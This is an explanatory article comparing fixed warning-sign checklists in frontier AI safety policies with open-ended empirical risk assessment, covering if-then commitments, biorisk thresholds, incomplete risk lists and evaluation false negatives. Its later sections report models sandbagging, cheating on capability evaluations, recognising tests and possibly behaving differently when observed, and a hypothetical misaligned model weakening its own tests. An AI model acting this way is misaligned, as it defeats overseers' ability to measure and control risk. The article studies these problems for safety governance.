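# Fixed Checklists and Empirical Risk Assessment for Frontier AI

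## What is a checklist of warning signs for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. The frontier moves as models improve, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by what systems can do rather than by a fixed size or amount of training compute. The companies that build these models and the governments that regulate them need a way to tell when a model is dangerous enough to require extra protection. A common answer is a checklist, a document that names abilities or test results in advance as warning signs and sets out what the developer must do if one of them appears.

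By December 2025, twelve companies had published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A document containing such rules is usually called a frontier safety policy. If a policy relies on a closed list of dangers, it doesn't require the company to act on a danger that isn't listed. The alternative is empirical risk assessment, in which investigators keep studying actual systems, weigh whatever dangers they find, and never treat the set of dangers as complete.

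### The basic terms

A *hazard* is an event or activity that could cause harm, such as releasing a model that can teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the risk from that release depends on how many people would try to grow the virus, how many would succeed and how many others would die. Both definitions follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. A *threat model* is a specific account of who or what causes a harm, by which route, and with what help from the AI. In one such account, a terrorist group with no biologist among its members uses a chatbot as its scientific adviser.

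A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do unprompted, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or what it tends to do. In May 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a set of 42 real software problems, each of which would take a person more than an hour, and counted how many it solved. An *indicator* is an observable result that people take as a sign that a danger is near or present. Anthropic's indicator was an average pass rate above 50 percent, which it took as a sign that the model might be able to do several hours of engineering work alone. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 problems.

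A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. An indicator is a measurement that stands in for that ability, and much of the later argument is about the gap between the two. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives indicators from thresholds in three steps. Researchers work out plausible ways for people to misuse a model, find the level of ability at which access to it would help significantly more than existing tools do, and then design tests to show when a model is getting close to that level.

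*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives a practical reason for monitoring capabilities even though risk is what matters. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, but it is much easier to measure.

### The if-then commitment

Most of these policies rest on the same kind of promise. Karnofsky (2024) describes it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. He calls X the tripwire. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

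METR worked out the original request to companies in early 2023 with advice from Paul Christiano and others, according to the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. The request was a question: which specific abilities, if your models showed them, would you today be unprepared to handle safely? Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company picks out as its most notable feature the commitment to pause training or delay release whenever a model's abilities outrun the company's safety procedures. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a good policy should contain:

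- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on
- the protections the developer needs in order to contain the danger
- evaluations that catch early signs
- a planned response, including a pause if protections cannot keep up
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer kept its word

OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) urged the major companies to publish detailed if-then commitments to cover the period before regulation was complete.

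Part of the appeal is political. People who think catastrophe is close and people who think the worry is premature can agree to the same if-then commitment, because each side expects to be right about whether the condition will be met. METR made this argument but added that the evaluations must be accurate enough. Karnofsky offers a partial remedy if they aren't. Practical tests are usually easier than the real task, so a developer can leave a buffer and put safeguards in place when results suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

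### One row, from harm to safeguard

Chemical or biological weapons appear in eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared, which makes them the natural row to follow.

The harm is mass death from a biological weapon. As Karnofsky describes it, someone with the right experience could make certain weapons on a fairly modest budget and without especially rare materials, but few people have that experience and even fewer would want to use it this way. A model that could stand in for a human specialist, answering questions and diagnosing problems from photographs, would remove this limit. Karnofsky's rough example is a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, who would have a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help.

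Companies define the capability that counts as a warning sign differently, as METR shows by setting the texts side by side, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anthropic's threshold, which it labelled CBRN-3, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon compares the model's help with other public research and tools, whereas the second version of OpenAI's framework compares it with the tools that were available in 2021.

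The ideal test of whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon would recruit novices, give half of them the model, tell everyone to build and release the weapon, and compare the results. That experiment is impossible to run, so Karnofsky lists increasingly distant substitutes. Volunteers could do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. A human expert could stand in for a future model over a chat channel, which would show where advice helps most. Or testers could just ask the model biology questions, on the reasoning that a model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser. This last kind of test is the cheapest, and it was the most common in 2024.

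Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the seven developers compared, only Anthropic had run a trial of this kind. However, the trial measured only the quality of written plans, which doesn't show whether participants could have produced a working weapon.

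A simpler test in the same battery is a clearer example of comparing a score with a threshold. Anthropic used four sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, covering scientific figures, laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and molecular cloning. The threshold was for a "well-elicited" model to match or beat human performance on all four. Testers elicit a model by trying to draw out its full ability through better prompts, extra training or added tools, though here they left out search and bioinformatics tools. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three sets but fell well short on figures, so strictly it had not crossed the threshold.

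Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, releasing Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2. ASL-3 makes it harder for outsiders to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and aims to stop users from getting help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met CBRN-3, but it could not clearly rule this out either. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling the step "precautionary and provisional". Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* in *TIME*, called the launch the first real test of the 2023 policy. Only eight months earlier, Karnofsky had thought that even the best models probably lacked this ability.

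So Anthropic decided on the safeguard by judging all the results together, rather than letting the row trigger it automatically. In this case, its judgement was more cautious than the multiple-choice test required. Anthropic has since changed the threshold itself. In its assessment of the later Claude Opus 5, it treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2), and keeps the ASL-3 protections.

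### Five points at which a list can close

At each step in that row, a policy can either fix a list in advance or leave it open to investigation. The lists cover harms, routes to harm, capabilities, tests, and safeguards. Most policies fix some of these lists and leave others open.

Meta's policy specifies both the harms it covers and the routes to them. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and METR quotes its rule that thresholds depend on how far a model would help someone carry out threat scenarios that Meta has already identified. A danger outside those scenarios does not count toward a threshold, however grave it is. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its framework, tracked four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy). It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned a team to find "unknown unknowns" and argue for new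 categories. But the limits on deployment depended on scores in the tracked categories, so a newly discovered danger had to be added to the list before those limits applied to it.

Anthropic's policy of March 2025 also tried to account for threats it had not listed, by calling for "a compelling case" that no omitted threat model posed substantial risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) quote this passage and object that the same policy set aside highly persuasive AI because it was not yet well enough understood.

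One document can be closed on some capabilities and open on others. That same Anthropic policy had a written threshold for weapons but none for cyberattacks, which the company promised to keep assessing until it knew enough to set one.

The contrast is sharper for tests. xAI's policy sets numerical pass marks. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions it is supposed to refuse in a biology and chemistry set, and its dishonesty rate must stay below 1 in 2 on a test of propensity that checks whether it lies under pressure. For one of its reviews of whether Claude Opus 4 could help experts develop novel biological threats, Anthropic had a specialist question the model over two days and write a report. The review used this report "rather than a fixed threshold", according to the system card, the document that sets out a model's test results.

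Safeguards are the last part of the checklist. Anthropic tied its ASL-3 safeguards to particular thresholds in advance. Karnofsky points out that Google DeepMind's first framework described a range of protections but left the company to decide case by case which ones each capability required.

The order of the five points matters because a closed point early in the process limits every later one. A developer with a fixed list of harms can keep improving its biology tests, but it will learn nothing from them about a harm missing from the list. A fixed pass mark at the end of an otherwise open process restricts the search less, though it can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a known danger. The difference between a checklist and research is therefore a matter of degree, and an objection that defeats a list closed at one point may barely apply to a list closed at another.

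### The two positions

Supporters of fixed lists want decisions that do not wait for agreement about how dangerous AI is. METR argues that when developers have to name the abilities they could not handle safely, they also learn which protections they need to build first. Bengio and colleagues want rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, so that governments are ready for a sudden jump without burdening everyone in the meantime. None of these arguments requires a complete list. Karnofsky accepts that risks nobody has yet thought of might matter more than the listed ones, but he replies that many different dangers call for the same protections, especially security for model weights, and that protections built for a listed danger may well help against an unlisted one.

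Collman and colleagues, writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that successfully guarding against every danger on a list of foreseeable ones is not enough. They want developers to estimate the total risk that their work poses to society and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. The estimate has to include the chance that the developer failed to foresee, detect, or contain a dangerous ability. It also has to include residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards, including from dangers that nobody identified. They want developers to put numbers on all of this, even if some are guesses, and revise them as understanding improves. A related proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Bengio and colleagues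 ask for both safety cases and automatic triggers.

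## Why might no list drawn up in advance be complete?

According to Collman and colleagues, a company writes its list by asking knowledgeable people to describe plausible disasters, then picking early warning signs for each one. The list covers whatever those people described. Collman and colleagues argue that it will leave out dangers that matter, and that more brainstorming won't fix this. They criticize the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025. They think frontier research is very likely to end in disaster on the scale of extinction, but they say that readers who fear much smaller catastrophes should still accept the criticism.

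Their case rests on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What the authors of a list can imagine

People can only list the dangers that occur to them, and they are bad at noticing how much they have left out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment about cars that won't start. Students used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, to estimate how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for all other problems. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief.

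Students with the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "other" and 39 percent under the three branches that the second group's tree left out. The second group should therefore have put about 47 percent under "other". They put only about twice as much there as the first group did, even though they were warned in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall, so an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer.

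The causes these people overlooked, such as ignition failure, are familiar to any driver. AI may add unfamiliar ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model, also trained on genomic data, that spots a biological threat human experts miss.

How much this matters depends on who is looking for the route to harm. To rule out misuse, testers have to find every route that a malicious person could find. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think a strong team might manage that, although matching a hostile state would be hard. Ruling out harm by a model acting on its own requires finding every route the model could find, and they are much less hopeful that testers could justifiably be confident of having done so. This premise is therefore a weaker objection to a list of weapons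 threats than to a list of ways to lose control of a model.

### Several routes to the same harm

Google DeepMind derived its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and then looking for the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need. Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no such set. In their example, deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, or good long-term planning and delegation might each be enough for a model to enable an engineered pathogen. A model that plans and delegates well, for instance, could pass the laboratory work to people who already know how to do it.

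A developer who tests for biological knowledge, finds little, and concludes that the model can't help make a pathogen has assumed that the knowledge is necessary. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model could help in another way. The developer could add the other two abilities, learning and planning, to the list, but these are general skills that companies are trying to improve in every model. A threshold low enough to be safe might rule out almost every model.

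Some of the missing items may not be capabilities. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many companies' policies focus on what a model can do or tends to do, which can hide the effect of how a developer configures it, who has access to it and which other systems it connects to. Two products built on the same model can therefore carry different risks even if their capability scores are identical.

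### Abilities that rise together

The third premise is that general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once. If a model crosses a threshold on the list, it may well have crossed another that nobody wrote down. Safeguards designed for the listed ability may not cover the unlisted one. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, or try to remove the relevant knowledge from it, without affecting another dangerous ability that appeared at the same time.

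Collman and colleagues give no measurements of how strongly dangerous abilities are correlated, and the premise that they are linked can also support the case for lists. If the link is strong, crossing a biology threshold is a rough sign of dangers outside biology, and broad protections would then cover some of those too. An unlisted danger can appear without any listed threshold being crossed if the link is weak. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that AI systems may have a very different mix of abilities from people, which makes a weak link more plausible, at least between abilities that go together in humans.

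A milder precursor may be strongly linked to a dangerous ability and still not give developers the early warning they hope for. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if both have a common cause, they may appear at the same time, leaving no time to prepare.

### Dangers that nobody understands well enough to list

A company can also leave out a danger that it knows about. Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it was poorly understood, although OpenAI had already listed persuasion in 2023. According to Collman and colleagues, a valid reason for leaving out super-persuasion would be evidence that the risk from it is below some stated level. Poor understanding of the risk makes a low estimate harder to defend.

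Under Meta's stricter rule, a catastrophe counted as plausible only if the company's staff could identify a causal pathway to it and define a threat scenario that they could simulate. Collman and colleagues grant that a failed search for a pathway is some evidence that none exists. But it isn't proof, and Meta's rule gives no weight to any danger that fails the test.

Rules like these skew the list toward dangers that people already understand, which are probably also the ones they are best at preventing. A good record against listed dangers is therefore weak evidence about how well people can prevent unlisted ones. This premise is the best documented of the four because the companies' own policies contain the evidence for it.

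Threats left off a list can also add up to a substantial risk even if each looks small alone. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic's promised "compelling case" dealt with each omitted threat separately, although what matters is their combined risk. A hundred independent threats with a 0.1 percent chance each would together pose a risk of almost 10 percent.

### The minefield and the total

Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to walking into a minefield. Developers have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they still can't detect. They find that most companies try in their policies to avoid detectable mines. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish research that improves detection. Almost no company has a plan for dangers that remain undetected. OpenAI's 2023 promise to analyse unknown categories of risk "as they emerge"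 isn't such a plan, because a danger can cause harm before anyone identifies it.

A developer that can't identify every danger can still estimate the total risk and decide whether to proceed. This is the reasoning behind the demand for a published estimate of total risk. The developer would also publish how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, how much residual risk it accepts, and how it reached each number.

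Estimating the total risk could lead a developer to different decisions than working from a list. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has listed five dangers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that unlisted dangers together have a 2 percent chance of causing one. If the dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.999⁵ × 0.98), or about 2.5 percent. Halving every listed risk would lower the total only to about 2.2 percent, and eliminating all five would still leave 2 percent. Halving just the unlisted risk would lower the total to about 1.5 percent.

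The result depends heavily on the 2 percent. Collman and colleagues remark that a 20 percent chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 2 percent or a 0.2 percent chance. With each of those figures as the unlisted risk, and the same five listed dangers, the calculation gives:

| Risk from unlisted dangers | Total risk | Total after halving every listed risk | Share of total risk removed |
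|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 20.2% | 1% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.45% | 36% |

Work on the list is clearly worthwhile in the bottom row but hardly matters in the top row, where the sensible response is to slow down or stop.

The calculation also assumes that safeguards against listed dangers do nothing about unlisted ones. Karnofsky rejects this assumption in his defence of if-then commitments. If the work that halved the listed risks also cut the unlisted risk by a quarter, the total would fall from about 2.5 percent to about 1.7 percent, and most of the improvement would come from the unlisted dangers. So a developer with an incomplete list should prefer broad safeguards to narrow ones, even if the narrow ones work slightly better against known dangers.

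### Insufficient or useless?

If a list is incomplete, a model may be dangerous even when it shows none of the listed signs. But a model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much, whether or not the list is complete. Barnett and Thiergart treat such results as firm lower bounds on ability. They also value evaluations as shared reference points for companies and governments that disagree about how fast AI is moving.

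xAI's draft policy of February 2025 shows how easily the two inferences run together. It called safeguards adequate "only if" the model's benchmark scores were within set limits. Read literally, that makes good scores necessary and leaves open what else is needed. As Collman and colleagues put it, you may be able to drive to London only if you have a car, but there could still be an ocean in the way.

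Barnett and Thiergart would keep capability thresholds but also require a developer to justify relying on its tests. The developer would publish the assumptions behind its evaluations, including the assumption that it has considered every relevant threat, and outside experts would judge whether it has justified them. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. A dangerous result from an incomplete list of tests could therefore justify a halt, but passing those tests wouldn't be enough to justify a release. This is a demanding rule, because Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified.

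### Putting a number on the unknown

There is a respectable argument for trying. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

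Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. If a developer relies on a closed list, one possible flaw is that the list has left something out. Nobody can calculate the chance of that precisely, but omitting it from the risk estimate amounts to treating it as zero.

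Collman and colleagues would accept a rough figure, such as a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by routes the developer hasn't anticipated. They expect critics to dispute any number a company publishes, and they see that dispute as a large part of the reason to publish one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly defends rough estimates, arguing that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management and that a decision-maker who must choose has nothing better to use.

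However, the fault-tree experiment is a reason to distrust such guesses. Developers who write a list and then estimate how much it leaves out will probably guess too low, as the students and the mechanics did. They also have a commercial reason to guess low, since a high number could frighten investors and attract regulators.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares the risks that engineers could have calculated for spacecraft and reactors with the risks that later experience revealed. Just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, Challenger's last, the true chance of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. A major study of nuclear reactors had predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of operation, but the actual rate was four to ten times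 higher, depending on whether one counts up to 2012 or only the early decades. The actual risk was about ten times the calculable risk for the early Soyuz rockets, which Soviet engineers built in a hurry. For the American Delta, the two were roughly equal, because failures of its predecessor had already exposed most of the defects.

An engineer can use these ratios as a safety margin by multiplying the calculated risk by a factor suited to the type of project. The illustrative AI figures above give a total of about five times the listed risk, the same as for the Shuttle, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support the AI figures. Benjamin and colleagues associate larger unknown risks with new technology, designs that go beyond their makers' knowledge, and schedule pressure. Frontier AI has all three, so a factor near one would be hard to defend.

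Choosing the factor is much harder. Rockets failed hundreds of times, and after each failure engineers could find the cause and remove it. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and nobody could learn from one that humanity didn't survive. The Shuttle ratio also mixes unknown dangers with known ones that people had underestimated. NASA knew before the accidents that the Shuttle's seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Unless another method can estimate what a search has missed, a number for unlisted AI dangers is mainly useful for exposing a developer's assumptions to criticism, and is too imprecise to show that a risk is acceptably small.

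### Could a few broad categories be enough?

Defenders of lists can reply that nobody needs to foresee every route to disaster if a few categories contain most of the severe harm. The fullest defence of short lists is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It recommends special treatment for a danger if the model adds to the risk from existing tools and there is a credible path to harm that could be severe, widespread, and sudden or irreversible. It sees agreement forming around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

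The forum doesn't claim that these three domains cover everything. Companies can handle other risks through their ordinary procedures and add a domain when the evidence changes. This is a reasonable way to ration expensive safeguards. But requiring a credible path brings back the bias toward well-understood dangers, and requiring sudden or irreversible harm leaves out slow damage that people could in principle reverse but might not. We also can't tell from agreement among developers what share of severe harm falls within the three domains.

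A survey of 272 experts suggests that the share may be too small to support the reply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 24 areas of risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10 percent or more if companies and governments took no additional measures. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the five areas with the most severe expected harm as dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. The forum's three domains fit capabilities and weapons well but largely miss the other three areas.

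The survey isn't decisive. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than the extinction that worries Collman and colleagues, and the three domains might cover a much larger share of the very worst outcomes. The experts also chose from a fixed set of 24 areas, so their answers can't measure risks outside it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a larger catalogue, gives defenders of fixed lists some support because it suggests that broad headings last longer than specific entries. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the catalogue grew from about 770 entries at its launch in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025, but all of them fit into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Much of the growth came from adding 31 more published frameworks, which can describe the same danger in different words, so the new entries aren't necessarily new dangers.

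In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify harms to society from AI using a series of yes-or-no questions. They ask whether a unified group is accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. The classification is complete by construction because the answers place every possible case in one of six categories, including one for systems whose impact was bigger than anyone expected.

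They also explain why completeness alone isn't very useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but help nobody. Their own scheme is useful because it directs attention to particular causes, such as harm from many interacting systems with no single owner. But a developer can't test for a category as broad as "bigger than expected". It has to choose specific tests, and that list may be incomplete. Broad categories therefore can't supply a complete set of tripwires. They work best as a guide to where to search, and as a basis for safeguards that don't depend on knowing how a harm would occur.

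### Can today's models reveal tomorrow's dangers?

If lists are incomplete, the obvious alternative is to study the models themselves. OpenAI took this view in 2023, writing that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was needed. Collman and colleagues doubt that more study would solve the problem. They argue that experiments on current systems are little help in predicting what will emerge in much more capable ones, and mostly improve our understanding of the past. This objection applies to empirical risk assessment as well as to closed lists.

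*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the submersible Titan to illustrate the problem. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to monitor the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and the hull imploded on a dive in June 2023. OceanGate had measurements but no theory for working out which readings were dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because engineers outside the company understood the danger and had warned it about the design, whereas even outside experts on AI disagree about what the readings mean.

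How serious the objection is depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model can examine it and discover dangers that weren't on anyone's list. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough testing at this stage could catch a sudden jump in a model's usefulness to criminals, if nobody steals the model first. A developer deciding whether to train the next model has no model to examine yet. If that model might act against its developers, training it or using it inside the company could be dangerous, and testing it afterward would be too late.

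For those decisions, Collman and colleagues want ways to reduce risk while understanding remains poor, and a willingness to stop. But they don't apply their scepticism evenly. They cite experiments in which current models behaved deceptively, and conclude that developers should assume more capable models may do the same. Inferring possible future danger from current models is easier to defend than inferring future safety, because one observed case of deception is enough to show that the danger is possible, while no number of honest answers from a current model can show that its successor will be safe.

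## Why can a listed warning sign fail to show?

A developer can list a danger, test for it and find nothing even though the danger exists. This is called a *false negative*. Adding items to the list doesn't prevent this error, because the danger was already listed.

### Why a test score is only a lower bound

Passing a test shows that a model has at least the ability tested, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't draw it out. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning before answering, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities. But someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to stop at the first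 attempt. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revised policy required testers to match the effort they would expect from such a person.

Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models' results on the same tasks across two testing systems. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on one system and 78 on the other, and two of the five models scored significantly higher on the older system. The effect was modest, and o3's gap almost disappeared on a larger set of tasks.

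The gap can widen after release, when users attach tools the testers didn't have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that such tools keep making models more capable. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models with search or code execution are increasingly useful for designing biological material. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can also bring out abilities the original test missed.

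Developers can test again as their models improve, but frequent testing leaves teams less time to improve the tests. Anthropic used to repeat its full evaluations after every three months of model improvements, but changed the interval to six months for this reason.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, and adds that the same review caught many cases of cheating. Such a review relies on the written reasoning being informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties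 that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Sometimes a warning sign doesn't show because the test has too few hard questions. By January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, but relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. It had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the rest. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. A test can't distinguish a model slightly above the level of its hardest questions from one far above it, so a model could cross a threshold beyond that level unnoticed.

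The lower bound holds only if the model really did the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its answer before they treat a high score as proof of ability.

### How much reassurance does a pass give?

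Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Its test catches 70 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous after it passes:

P(dangerous, given a pass) = P(dangerous) × P(pass if dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

= (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would also clear 720 of the 800 safe models, so 60 of the 780 models that pass, or 7.7 percent, would be dangerous. If the catch rate fell to 40 percent, the test would miss 120 dangerous models, and 120 of the 840 that pass, or 14.3 percent, would be dangerous. The developer would see the same passing result in both cases, even though the remaining risk had nearly doubled.

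The starting estimate matters at least as much as the test:

| Chance of danger before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 70% | After a pass, if the test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would struggle to estimate the actual values. A medical laboratory can measure how often a new test detects an illness by trying it on patients with confirmed diagnoses. AI developers have no comparable set of models known to be catastrophically dangerous. They can estimate how often a test misses a particular ability, for example by retesting with better elicitation, but only for abilities that the better elicitation reveals.

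Running more tests can reduce the risk. If a second test also catches 70 percent of dangerous models and its misses are independent of the first test's, only 18 of the 200 dangerous models pass both. If the same 80 safe models set off false alarms on both tests, a model that passes both has an 18 in 738, or 2.4 percent, chance of being dangerous.

Suppose instead that 40 of the 60 dangerous models the first test missed got through because they recognised it as a test and behaved well. They will do the same in later tests of the same kind. The other 20 got through by chance, and a second test would catch most of those. The risk after two passes is then about 5.6 percent, and no number of further tests of the same kind can bring it below 5.3 percent. To reduce it further, the developer needs a method that models can't pass this way.

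Shared flaws can be hard to spot because tests that look different may depend on the same tools. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. A misaligned model given that task could in principle weaken many tests at once.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can now recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its testing of models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models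 can also often tell when they are being tested.

The 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model raised the question of whether it was being tested. It does not measure how often the answer changed the model's behavior, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use. If a model suspected a test just as often when working for a customer, it might behave the same way in both settings, and its test results would then still be a good guide.

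Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. In its automated audits, an investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post argues that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

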